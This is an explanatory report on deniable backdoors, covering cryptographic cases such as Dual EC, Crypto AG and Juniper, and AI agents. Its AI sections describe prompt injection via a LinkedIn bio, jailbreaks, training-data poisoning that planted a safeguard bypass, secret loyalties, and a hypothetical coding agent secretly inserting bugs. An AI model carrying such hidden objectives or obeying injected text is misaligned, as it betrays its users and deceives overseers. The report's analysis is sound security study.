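# Deniable backdoors and government interest in exploitable AI systems

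## What a deniable backdoor is and how an AI agent can carry one

A deniable backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately builds into a computer system and disguises as an honest mistake. The idea comes from computer security, especially cryptography, where intelligence agencies have long wanted to read what other people encrypt. It now applies to artificial intelligence too, because companies and government offices let AI systems read their email, edit their files and write their software. Anyone who can secretly steer such a system gains the same access.

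A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness of any origin that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to repair it (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or a hidden behaviour of it, that someone put there on purpose.

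"Vulnerability" therefore describes what a weakness allows, while "backdoor" also describes how it got there. The two can look identical. Some versions of Apple's operating systems contained a duplicated line of code that made the software skip part of its check on a server's signature and report success every time, so an attacker on the network could pose as any website. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, see no reason to think that anyone inserted the line maliciously, but they point out that one engineer with access to the code could easily have added the same line deliberately.

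### What a saboteur wants from a weakness

The same paper offers the most useful scheme for comparing weaknesses. It distinguishes the saboteur, who adds the weakness, from the attacker, who later exploits it, and from the victim and the defender. The term "saboteur" doesn't imply intent, so it also covers a programmer who adds a weakness by mistake. Schneier and colleagues rate each weakness as low, medium or high on ten properties, where a high rating always favours the saboteur. They call the ratings subjective.

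Three of the properties concern secrecy. *Undetectability* is the difficulty of finding the weakness. Testers can find some flaws by running the program, but others take a review of the source code or a new mathematical insight. For most saboteurs, this difficulty determines how long the weakness stays useful. *Lack of conspiracy* is high when few people need to know about the sabotage. This matters because any of them might talk. *Plausible deniability* is the extent to which the weakness could pass for a benign error after its discovery. A government whose backdoor looks like a mistake still loses its access once the flaw is fixed, but it may escape the diplomatic and commercial consequences.

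Utility covers what an attacker gets out of the weakness. *Ease of use* is how much computing and logistical effort an attack takes. *Severity* is how directly the weakness gives the attacker what they want. For example, a cipher that leaks a few bits of a key is less useful to them than one that leaks the whole key. *Durability* is how hard the weakness is to remove once defenders know of it. A flaw in one program may need only a one-line fix, while a flaw in an official standard can remain for years after it is exposed. *Monitorability* is the saboteur's ability to notice when other people exploit the weakness. A saboteur who sees a rival using it can limit the damage by anonymously tipping off the manufacturer.

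The remaining three properties describe scope. *Scale* is the number of potential victims, which matters most for mass surveillance. *Precision* is the saboteur's ability to weaken only the systems of chosen targets. Without it, the saboteur has to weaken everyone's systems, possibly including its own government's, to reach one person's. *Control* is the power to decide who can exploit the weakness, even after its existence becomes public.

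### The Debian error and Dual EC

Two faulty random number generators show how these properties conflict. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so a weak source of randomness undermines every key that depends on it.

In April 2006 a user of Debian, a free operating system, reported that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was triggering warnings in a tool that checks programs for memory errors. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) recounts that the Debian developer Kurt Roeckx traced the warnings to two lines in the random number generator. He asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing them, admitting that he did not know what effect this would have. The few replies did not object, and one, from an OpenSSL address, favoured removal "if it helps with debugging". Roeckx took out both lines. Removing one was harmless, but the other had mixed nearly all the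 fresh unpredictable data into the generator.

After the change, the only input that still varied was the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program. Cox (2008) worked out in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that an affected machine could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size for SSH, a common method of logging in to remote computers. That is about 15 bits of unpredictability, so an attacker could compute every possible key in advance and try them in turn.

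The faulty version entered Debian on 17 September 2006. Users learned of it on 13 May 2008, when Weimer (2008) advised them in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* to recreate every key the affected versions had generated. The error lasted so long partly because the output of any single run still looked random, and only a comparison between runs or machines would show the repeats. Cox could think of no plausible test that would have caught it. He noted that the process number had helped hide the fault, because without it every machine would have produced the same keys and someone would have noticed sooner.

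The episode looks innocent. The developer asked in public, under his own name, and people who should have known better told him to go ahead. Schneier and colleagues treat it as an honest mistake and use it as their model of plausible deniability for that reason, since the same flaw, if planned, could still have been blamed on an engineer who knew too little cryptography.

Their contrasting case is Dual EC, a random number generator in a US government standard. The US signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), allegedly chose the generator's constants, which are two points on an elliptic curve. Whoever chooses the points can keep a secret number that relates them, and can use it with a short stretch of the generator's output to predict what comes next. Anyone else would first have to find that number by solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers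 rely on being infeasible.

| Property (high favours the saboteur) | Debian error | Dual EC |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectability | high | medium |
| Lack of conspiracy | high | low |
| Plausible deniability | high | low |
| Ease of use | medium | medium |
| Severity | high | medium |
| Durability | low | high |
| Monitorability | medium | low |
| Scale | high | low |
| Precision | medium | low |
| Control | low | high |

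These ratings come from Schneier and colleagues' summary chart. Their text differs from the chart in places. For example, they describe the Debian flaw as very easy to use and the durability of Dual EC as moderate. The individual ratings are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

The important contrast is between deniability and control. Anybody who learned of the Debian flaw could use it. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a first-person account by someone who found the flaw nearly a year before it was announced and did not report it. The writer says attackers were still exploiting it sixteen years after the announcement. A state that had planted such a flaw would have exposed its own citizens to every rival who found it. Dual EC avoids that problem because only the holder of the secret number can use the backdoor. But nobody obtains such a number through carelessness,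 so proof that someone holds it rules out an innocent explanation. None of the historical cases in the paper does well on every criterion, and the design work needed for control and precision tends to involve more people and look less like an accident.

### How an AI agent works and how outsiders can steer it

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and process language. Given some text, it computes a likely continuation piece by piece. The result depends on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly in response to examples, so no programmer writes them.

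An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, files, a browser or a code editor. Software around the model treats some of its output as commands, carries them out, and passes the results back as text. The model then decides its next step, often without a person watching.

This arrangement has a weakness even if no one sabotages it. Tom's Hardware, in *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam*, reported on a software developer who was tired of automated messages from recruiters. The developer added a line to the "About" section of a LinkedIn profile, telling any AI that read it to address the developer as "My Lord" and write in the Old English of about the year 900. A recruiter's message later greeted "My Lord Arthur" and described a financial crime start-up in something close to Old English.

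That is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given it. The recruiter had asked for a sales message and meant the profile only to supply facts for it, but the model received both as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to developers assuming a firm boundary between instructions and data that current language models do not enforce. The LinkedIn injection only produced an odd email, but a similar one could do real harm if the agent had access to a company's files.

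A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. If the recruiter had worded a request so that the tool wrote a fraudulent message against its training, that would have been a jailbreak. The user usually carries out a jailbreak to get past the developer's rules, whereas a prompt injection usually comes from a third party and the user is its victim.

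### Hidden objectives

Prompt injection and jailbreaks attack a model through its inputs, and can work even if nobody has tampered with the model. A saboteur can also tamper with the model itself. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describes three kinds of hidden objective that an attacker might train into a model.

The crudest kind is a systematic bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. Because it appears in all contexts, evaluators can find it by asking the model many questions on sensitive subjects. Proving that someone put it there is harder, because the mix of training text can produce a slant that nobody intended. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

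A triggered backdoor stays dormant until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. The trigger may be a meaningless string of characters or something in the surroundings, such as signs that the model is working on US government software. Ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally until then. Banerjee and Aarne think such backdoors are already feasible. They cite a security researcher who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from, after which users could bypass its safeguards.

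The third kind is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests wherever the model can. It needs no trigger, so the model would have to judge for itself when to act on it and when to behave normally. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as the gravest long-term threat. In 2026 they judged that models lacked the awareness and agency for it but might soon acquire them.

All three are easier to hide because models learn their behaviour through training. In ordinary software, a reviewer or security tool can flag a tampered line of code. Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoned training examples instead become part of the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace. A backdoor is also easier to deny because developers often cannot explain odd behaviour even in models that nobody has tampered with.

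The trade-off between control and deniability still applies, though. A model that misbehaves only when it sees one random string gives its saboteur tight control, but the string looks like strong evidence of sabotage once an investigator finds it. A vaguer trigger is easier to explain away. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented scenario, set in 2028, in which a compromised coding agent introduces subtle bugs only into American software. Each bug looks like an ordinary mistake, and the bugs are rare enough to stay within the normal error rate of AI-written code.

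An agent could also carry a deniable weakness without any hidden objective. Its maker might train it less thoroughly to resist injected instructions, or give it more access than its task requires. By Schneier and colleagues' criteria, such a weakness would resemble the Debian error because it would be easy to excuse, easy to arrange, and open to any attacker who tried to exploit it.

### Four routes to an exploitable system

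A state that wants exploitable systems can get them without planting anything. It can end up with them in at least four ways, which leave very different traces.

A backdoor, strictly defined, is a weakness that someone planted. Planting it requires a particular person to act, such as by changing the code, choosing constants or supplying a batch of training data, and investigators can in principle trace the act to that person.

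The second route is through the law. In the 1990s, US export rules limited companies to 40-bit keys in products for foreign customers. To sell 64-bit keys abroad, the makers of Lotus Notes, an office communication program, had it encrypt 24 of the 64 bits under a key belonging to the NSA and attach the result to each message. The NSA then had to search 2^40 possibilities, while everyone else had to search 2^64, about 17 million times as many. The company documented the mechanism openly, although many customers may not have known of it. People can read and contest a legal requirement of this kind, unless the order itself is secret.

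The third is withholding, in which a government finds a flaw in someone else's product and uses it instead of telling the manufacturer. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, the charter that the White House published in 2017 for such decisions, gives priority to disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The flaw may be an innocent error, but the decision to keep it secret is deliberate, and the record of that decision is usually classified.

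The last route is to neglect a widely known weakness. Prompt injection is the obvious candidate because, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the National Cyber Security Centre has warned that it may never be fully mitigated as a category and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact. A government could decline to fund defences, set no minimum standard and buy vulnerable agents itself, while its intelligence service exploited the weakness. By the definitions above, this is not a backdoor, because nobody put the weakness there on purpose, and so there is no culprit. It is also the hardest of the four routes to prove, because a government that privately welcomed the weakness would act the same way as one that merely had other priorities, and both could truthfully say that the problem is difficult.

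## How states have secretly weakened standards and products

Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA allegedly backdoored, is one of the best-documented examples of a weakness planted by a state. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme behind it. Freedom-of-information requests then uncovered internal emails, and the standards body that approved the generator reviewed its own conduct.

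That body was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST writes its cryptographic standards for unclassified federal systems, but companies around the world follow them too. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. These two missions can conflict.

### Dual EC and its two points

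In 1998, X9, a committee that sets standards for the US financial industry, began working on a standard for random number generators. NIST and the NSA did most of the writing, and in 2005 they began turning much the same text into a NIST publication, SP 800-90. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote SP 800-90, recalls in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that NIST provided two of the publication's four generators and the NSA provided the other two, including Dual EC.

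Dual EC keeps a secret internal number, its state. At each step it combines the state with a fixed point on an elliptic curve, P, to get the next state, and combines the state with another fixed point, Q, to get its output. Mathematicians have a rule for adding points on such a curve, so it makes sense to add Q to itself many times. The published relation between the two points is

P = dQ

which means that adding Q to itself d times gives P. Some number d satisfies this for the points in the standard, however the designers chose them. The question is whether anyone knows it. This d is the secret number that opens the backdoor, because it leads from the generator's output to its next state. A designer can easily pick d first and then compute a matching pair of points, while an outsider cannot feasibly work back from the points to d.

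A designer can also prove that they don't know d, usually by deriving the points from a published seed with a fixed, repeatable procedure whose output nobody can control. NIST could have asked for this, and one of its staff nearly did.

### The question about Q

On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, to ask where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the exchange. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key corresponds to the secret number in the formula, so whoever made Q could have kept it. Johnson added that the designers could instead have generated Q in a standard, checkable way, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood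 at the time why this mattered.

Two cryptographers at the company Certicom had worked out the backdoor by January 2005, the priority date of a patent application in which they described how to exploit it and how to avoid it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the X9 committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

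NIST kept the NSA's points and added an appendix on how to make new ones, but advised users against doing so on the grounds that they might choose weak points. Products had to use the original points to pass the government's certification tests, which many companies needed in order to sell to federal agencies. Kelsey says nobody seems ever to have used new points.

### Standardisation despite the bias

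A separate defect gave NIST another reason to drop Dual EC. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was biased. He called the practical effect modest but thought the flaw unacceptable in a generator promoted for its mathematical rigour. Two months later Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology published a stronger version of the result and concluded that Dual EC was insecure.

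The simplest fix for the bias was to discard more of each output. This would also have made the backdoor impractical to use, although none of the published criticism had yet mentioned a backdoor. The NSA maintained that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST published SP 800-90 in June 2006 without correcting the bias.

By then Dual EC was already an international standard. According to Bernstein and colleagues, in 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had nearly finished its own standard for random number generators, which did not include Dual EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual EC with the same points. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

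In the original version of the algorithm, the backdoor often failed when a product mixed fresh input into the generator between requests. In March 2007 NIST added a step that made the backdoor work in those cases. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have given better protection without helping an attacker.

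That August, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow explained in a short talk at Crypto, the main annual cryptography conference, that whoever had generated P and Q could have kept a backdoor. In November, Bruce Schneier warned readers of *Wired* not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers.

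In its answer, NIST put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a backdoor that relies on a secret number leaves no evidence if nobody reveals the number. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, collected assessments from outside experts who later reviewed the episode. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, agreed with a NIST employee that NIST had asked whether it believed there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain one.

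### The Snowden reports and the payment to RSA

After 2007 most academic cryptographers considered Dual EC dead. On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published articles based on Snowden's documents. In *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, Ball, Borger and colleagues reported that the NSA used supercomputers, court orders and behind-the-scenes persuasion against the encryption that protects everyday communications. The agency codenamed the effort Bullrun, and according to ProPublica's *Revealed*, it included work to weaken the standards that software developers adopt.

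A related programme, the SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project, dealt with companies and, according to The Guardian, was allotted $254.9 million in the 2013 budget request. Officials wrote in the request that the project covertly influenced the designs of commercial products to make them exploitable. Felten quotes another line from it: "To the consumer and other adversaries, however, the systems' security remains intact." The officials evidently believed that they could weaken a product for themselves alone. By 2013, according to SiliconANGLE (2013), the project had also found ways into some encryption chips, either by getting chipmakers to insert backdoors or by secretly using existing flaws.

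The *New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in the Dual EC standard. It also reported that the agency had privately described getting the standard accepted as "a challenge in finesse".

Dual EC was also widely distributed. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) counted it in 66 of 401 validated implementations of the NIST generators, although only six of those offered no alternative. These figures don't measure how many customers used it. The most important case was BSAFE, a toolkit that the security company RSA sold to software makers, because it used Dual EC by default.

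*Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, a Reuters investigation (Menn, 2013), reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. That was more than a third of what the division selling BSAFE had earned in the previous year, according to IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden NSA Scandal*. The contract also helped the NSA argue for Dual EC at NIST. RSA adopted the generator before NIST approved it, and the NSA then cited its early use inside the government as a reason for approval, according to an official familiar with the proceedings in the Reuters text carried by Lincoln Daily News. Former RSA employees said that no technical staff raised the alarm because business managers had handled the deal.

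RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to put a known flawed random number generator into its products. Schneier's *NSA Spying* quotes the company's explanation that it had chosen the generator, Dual EC, in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in strengthening encryption. The denial could still be true if RSA took a payment without knowing of the flaw at the time. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy called the denial an artfully worded "quasi-denial".

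### Whether the backdoor worked, and who knew

Nobody outside the NSA has produced the secret number d, so nobody has used the actual backdoor in public. In April 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven other researchers published the next best test. They replaced the points in four widely used encryption libraries with their own, for which they knew the secret number, and then tried to break protected web connections. They succeeded in every case where Dual EC was running. For the RSA and Microsoft libraries, the attack took between a few seconds and about three hours on a small research cluster. The fourth library, a certified version of OpenSSL, crashed during its own self-test whenever Dual EC was switched on, so probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in it. The team had to fix the bug before they could attack the library.

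A month later Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, told a conference that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and demonstrate the attack in real life, and that no one had done it yet.

The experts who reviewed NIST's records agreed that Dual EC should never have entered the standard, but differed on how much they could prove. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer, considered it almost certain. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw many procedural failures but no clear signs in NIST's account that NIST or the NSA had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, found NIST negligent and said he had too little information to judge whether it was complicit. The reviewers worked quickly and saw few original documents, and the NSA sent nobody to the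 main meeting.

The NSA has still not settled whether Dual EC had a backdoor. In early 2015 Michael Wertheimer, then its director of research, wrote in a mathematics journal that the agency's failure to drop support for Dual EC after researchers found the potential backdoor was "regrettable". Baez, Bartlett and colleagues (2015), a group of mathematicians and cryptographers, replied that he had worked hard to suggest there was no backdoor but never directly denied one. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, a blog post on the same article, adds that the NSA refused to cooperate when NIST tried to learn how the points were chosen.

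NIST advised against Dual EC within days of the September 2013 reports. NIST (2014) announced in April that it had removed the generator from its draft guidance. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* records that NIST published the final version without it on 24 June 2015. Dual EC had been in the NIST standard for nine years, almost eight of them after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. NIST also began reforming how it writes standards.

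### How each step stayed deniable

Taken one at a time, most of the steps had an innocent explanation.

Bernstein and colleagues know of no document published at the time that identified the NSA as the source of Dual EC. SP 800-90 listed Kelsey and his NIST colleague Elaine Barker as its authors and named the NSA's co-authors only in the acknowledgements. Several NSA employees took part in the 2004 workshop, but Johnson gave the talk on Dual EC. Slides that Kelsey made in December 2013 confirmed the agency's role. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) quotes them as tracing P and Q to the generator's designers at the NSA.

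Dual EC was thousands of times slower than its competitors, which would normally have ruled it out. In his presentation, Johnson justified the slowness by claiming "increased assurance", because the generator's security supposedly rested on a single well-studied mathematical problem. Few people at NIST could challenge this claim because, according to Felten, the institute then had no expert on elliptic curves. In an internal draft of the section explaining why one might choose Dual EC, Kelsey wrote that he was "really blowing smoke" and asked for help from people who understood the subject, including "the NSA guys".

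Secrecy about Dual EC's constants looked normal for an intelligence agency. The NSA had also chosen the seed numbers used to generate NIST's elliptic curves, and Rivest noted that it had not justified the resulting curves either. Lipner objected that secrecy served no defensive purpose for Dual EC, since public methods of generating the constants were equally secure.

Finally, the NSA said it had to protect existing users. The Defense Department already had devices with these points and wanted them certified. George later described the agency's request the same way and said that nobody else would use a generator so ugly and slow. Preneel thought the argument about existing users was very weak. Two machines can communicate with different random number generators, so NIST could have certified the old devices and still recommended other points to everyone else. George's account also doesn't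 explain why the agency would pay RSA to make the generator a commercial default.

The innocent explanations are much less convincing together. The generator was slow and biased, discussion of its constants was forbidden, certification rules favoured those constants, and there was a payment to spread the generator. All of this makes sense if the NSA wanted a backdoor, and it is hard to think of another purpose that would explain it all.

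### Crypto AG

A state that controls a manufacturer can choose which customers receive weak equipment, whereas a weakened standard affects everyone who follows it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments for most of the second half of the twentieth century. More than 120 countries bought them, and customers valued Swiss neutrality. In February 2020 the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported, largely from an internal CIA history, that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018.

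The weakening began before the purchase, because the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had cooperated with American codebreakers since the 1950s. Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system* describes how the weakening worked on the CX-52, a mechanical cipher machine. The machine was practically unbreakable when set up well, but if a customer set it up badly, its sequence of settings soon repeated and codebreakers could read the messages. In some cases the company altered the manual so that customers who followed the instructions for "proper" use got a sequence that soon repeated.

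In the early 1960s Peter Jenks of the NSA found a neater method. He modified the CX-52 so that it always produced a long cycle that he could predict. Crypto AG sold this version as more secure, and customers ordered it in quantity. Jenks did the same with the company's first electronic machines, which looked robust. Designing them took skill because a customer's experts might test the machine.

During the 1970s, several customers noticed weaknesses, as did Crypto AG employees who knew nothing of the arrangement. The company usually replied that the algorithm was old and that an improved version would come out soon. This was a good excuse because ciphers do age, but the company could not repeat it indefinitely.

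The backdoor in the CSE-280, a voice encryptor, was particularly hard to explain. Its designers, working with the German cipher authority, had hidden the key in the signal at the start of every transmission, so anyone who knew the method could reconstruct it. Peter Frutiger, the company's chief developer, discovered this himself. When Syria found it too in 1976 and complained, he gave the Syrians a fix that made their machines unbreakable. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA was furious and Frutiger lost his job.

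Suspicions about Crypto AG became public long before proof did. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Bühler knew nothing about the operation, but after his release he told journalists about his suspicions. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the machines, and the company denied it. In 2020 the CIA and the BND still declined to comment, although officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the weakened machines since 1993.

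States also used companies they did not own. In 1983 the Dutch firm Text Lite began selling the PX-1000, a pocket terminal that encrypted messages with DES, the US government's encryption standard. Crypto Museum recounts that the NSA turned to the electronics company Philips, which bought the entire stock and reissued the product with an algorithm from the NSA. The new cipher had a 64-bit key, which looked stronger than the 56-bit key of DES. Crypto Museum later analyzed the algorithm and found that only 32 of the 64 bits had any effect. An eavesdropper who knew this had about four billion keys to try, roughly four billion times fewer than with a full 64-bit key.

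### GEA-1 and TEA1

Two later ciphers for radio networks had the same fault as the PX-1000. Their effective key lengths were much shorter than stated.

The GEA-1 cipher protected mobile data on GPRS, the system that brought the internet to second-generation phones. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced it in 1998 and kept the design secret. Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained the algorithm and published an analysis in 2021. The cipher had a 64-bit key, but they found that an interaction between two of its three internal components reduced its strength to 40 bits, which cut the number of keys an attacker had to try by a factor of about 17 million. They judged this interaction so unlikely to arise by chance that the designers must have put it there to weaken the cipher.

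ETSI confirmed to journalists that it had followed export rules limiting the strength of GEA-1. It had told manufacturers to stop supporting the cipher in new phones from 2013, but the researchers still found it in several later models. The weakness had lasted more than twenty years. The practical harm by 2021 was small because networks had mostly moved to other ciphers.

TEA1 is a cipher for TETRA, a radio system that police, emergency services and armed forces use in more than 100 countries. ETSI developed several ciphers for TETRA in the 1990s and intended TEA1 for export and civil users. The ciphers officially had 80-bit keys, and their algorithms were secret. In 2021 researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue recovered the algorithms and found that TEA1 internally reduced its key to 32 bits. Crypto Museum reports that they could break it in a minute on an ordinary laptop and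 in twelve hours on a laptop from 1998, which undermines the defence that the cipher was adequate for its time.

Midnight Blue published its findings in 2023 and called the reduction a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said it had designed TETRA's security with national security agencies, under export controls that determined how strong the encryption could be.

ETSI later admitted the limit on both ciphers but had not disclosed it beforehand. The export rules were public, and buyers could have decided whether 40-bit or 32-bit security was enough if the ciphers had been labelled that way. Instead, they were labelled 64-bit and 80-bit, and the secrecy of the algorithms hid the actual strength of each cipher for more than two decades.

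### DES, weakened and strengthened

The NSA both weakened and strengthened DES, which NIST's predecessor developed in the 1970s from an IBM design. Schneier and colleagues report that IBM originally planned a 64-bit key, the NSA asked for 48 bits, and the two sides settled on 56. The shorter key made exhaustive search 256 times easier than IBM had intended. Everyone could see this, and critics said at the time that it suited an agency with unusually powerful computers.

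The NSA also suggested changes to the S-boxes, tables inside the cipher that scramble the data. It did not explain them, and for years people suspected that the new tables hid a backdoor. The reason for the changes became clear after academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method that compares how a cipher treats pairs of similar messages. IBM and the NSA had already known of the method in the 1970s. Lipner's assessment for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology describes the consensus that the changes protected DES against it. He adds that the original tables would have left IBM's earlier design with less than 56 bits of strength, despite its longer key.

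The motive for DES's short key is still disputed. Lipner notes that it made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the day. Felten knew of no technical justification, since a 64-bit version would have been just as fast, and he saw the short key as an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives. Baez and colleagues state that the agency shortened the key to make DES breakable. The key was too short by the 1980s, according to Preneel. NIST did not withdraw its support for DES until 2004.

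The NSA's silence about the DES S-boxes wrongly suggested that they had been weakened. People who remembered this had grounds to trust later unexplained NSA contributions, and NIST extended the same trust to the unexplained points in Dual EC.

### How someone took over Juniper's backdoor

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The code could let an attacker decrypt private connections that passed through the firewall. A separate change let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator.

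Stephen Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the first of these in 2016. Juniper had added Dual EC to ScreenOS in 2008 with its own point Q and had never explained how it generated the point. The company said this was safe because a second generator processed the output before anyone saw it, but a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's code and replaced Q with another value, which stayed in place for about three years. Anyone who knew the secret number for the new Q could now read the traffic, and anyone who had known the number for the old one lost that ability.

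The intruder had to write almost no code because Juniper's product already contained a complete backdoor mechanism, and changing one constant was enough to give someone else control of it. Felten had warned in June 2014 that the standard let a vendor, or a malicious insider at a vendor, substitute points whose secret number they knew.

Juniper first restored its earlier Q and then removed Dual EC. It has never publicly explained where that earlier Q came from, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the intruder took over someone else's backdoor or was the first to have a key. In 2020 Reuters reported that Juniper had told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had converted the mechanism the NSA first created. The following year Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had pressed Juniper to include Dual EC, and that investigators had linked the 2012 intrusion to a Chinese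 hacking group.

### Deniability and control

| Case | Innocent explanation on offer | Who could exploit the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | Honest points, generated in secret | The holder of the secret number |
| Crypto AG machines | Old designs, careless users | Anyone who worked out the flaw |
| GEA-1 and TEA1 | Export rules | Anyone who obtained and analysed the cipher |
| DES key length | Limits of 1970s chips | Anyone with enough computing power |
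| ScreenOS from 2012 | None for the altered point | Whoever knew the number for the new Q |

As with the Debian error, the weaknesses that were easiest to deny gave their makers the least control over who could exploit them. Crypto AG could blame an ageing algorithm because honest engineers also produce machines with short cycles, but a Syrian cryptographer could find and use the flaw as readily as an American one. The makers relied on secrecy, the mathematical difficulty of spotting the flaw and their greater computing power. The advantage in computing power disappears with time. A 40-bit search that needed serious equipment in the 1990s is trivial now, and old ciphers stay in service long after the agencies that weakened them have lost that advantage.

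Dual EC did not age in this way, but specialists recognised within about two years that its points could hide a backdoor. After that, the NSA could plausibly deny a backdoor only as long as nobody proved that it held d, and nobody has. Customers and foreign governments reacted without waiting for proof, which caused commercial and diplomatic damage.

Juniper's case also shows that a state can lose control of a backdoor even if nobody works out its secret number. The difficulty of computing discrete logarithms protected that number, and by every public account nobody ever solved for it. But intruders could still change the points stored in the software. A state that persuades companies to install a backdoor only it can use must therefore trust every one of those companies to stop intruders from altering it. Juniper sold its firewalls to US government agencies, so the government that had promoted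 Dual EC was among the potential victims.

Senator Ron Wyden pressed the NSA about the episode. His office said the agency told them in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report. By 2020 the agency said it could not find the document.

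## When the law orders a way in

A government can use the law, rather than secretly planted weaknesses, to get into protected data or systems. It can order companies to give it access that other outsiders are not meant to have, which engineers and officials call exceptional access. The designers of such a scheme must decide who holds the key or the technical capability, and who may order its use. The hard part is keeping everyone else out, because a lock opens for anyone who has the right key, whether or not they are entitled to it.

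### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed it around Skipjack, a secret cipher whose 80-bit key made it much stronger than DES. In return, users had to accept key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. Each chip had its own key, split into two parts that were useless separately. NIST would keep one part and a branch of the Treasury Department would keep the other.

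At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could identify the chip from this block, obtain both parts of its key and decrypt the call. Anyone else would have had to break Skipjack. The receiving chip would not work without a valid block, which was supposed to stop people from using the encryption without the escrow.

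In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could defeat that safeguard by making a chip accept a false block. They would keep the strong encryption, but the government could not recover the key. The scheme could therefore miss the people with the most reason to evade it. Blaze had not broken Skipjack, so ordinary users' calls were no less safe than before.

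Clipper also sold badly. Its use was voluntary, foreign customers did not want telephones whose keys the US government held, and people could already download strong encryption software for free. The government had given up on the chip by 1996. It published Skipjack, the chip's cipher, in 1998. Outside cryptographers have found no practical attack on the full cipher, and no one has found a backdoor in Clipper other than the one the government announced.

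### Wiretaps by design

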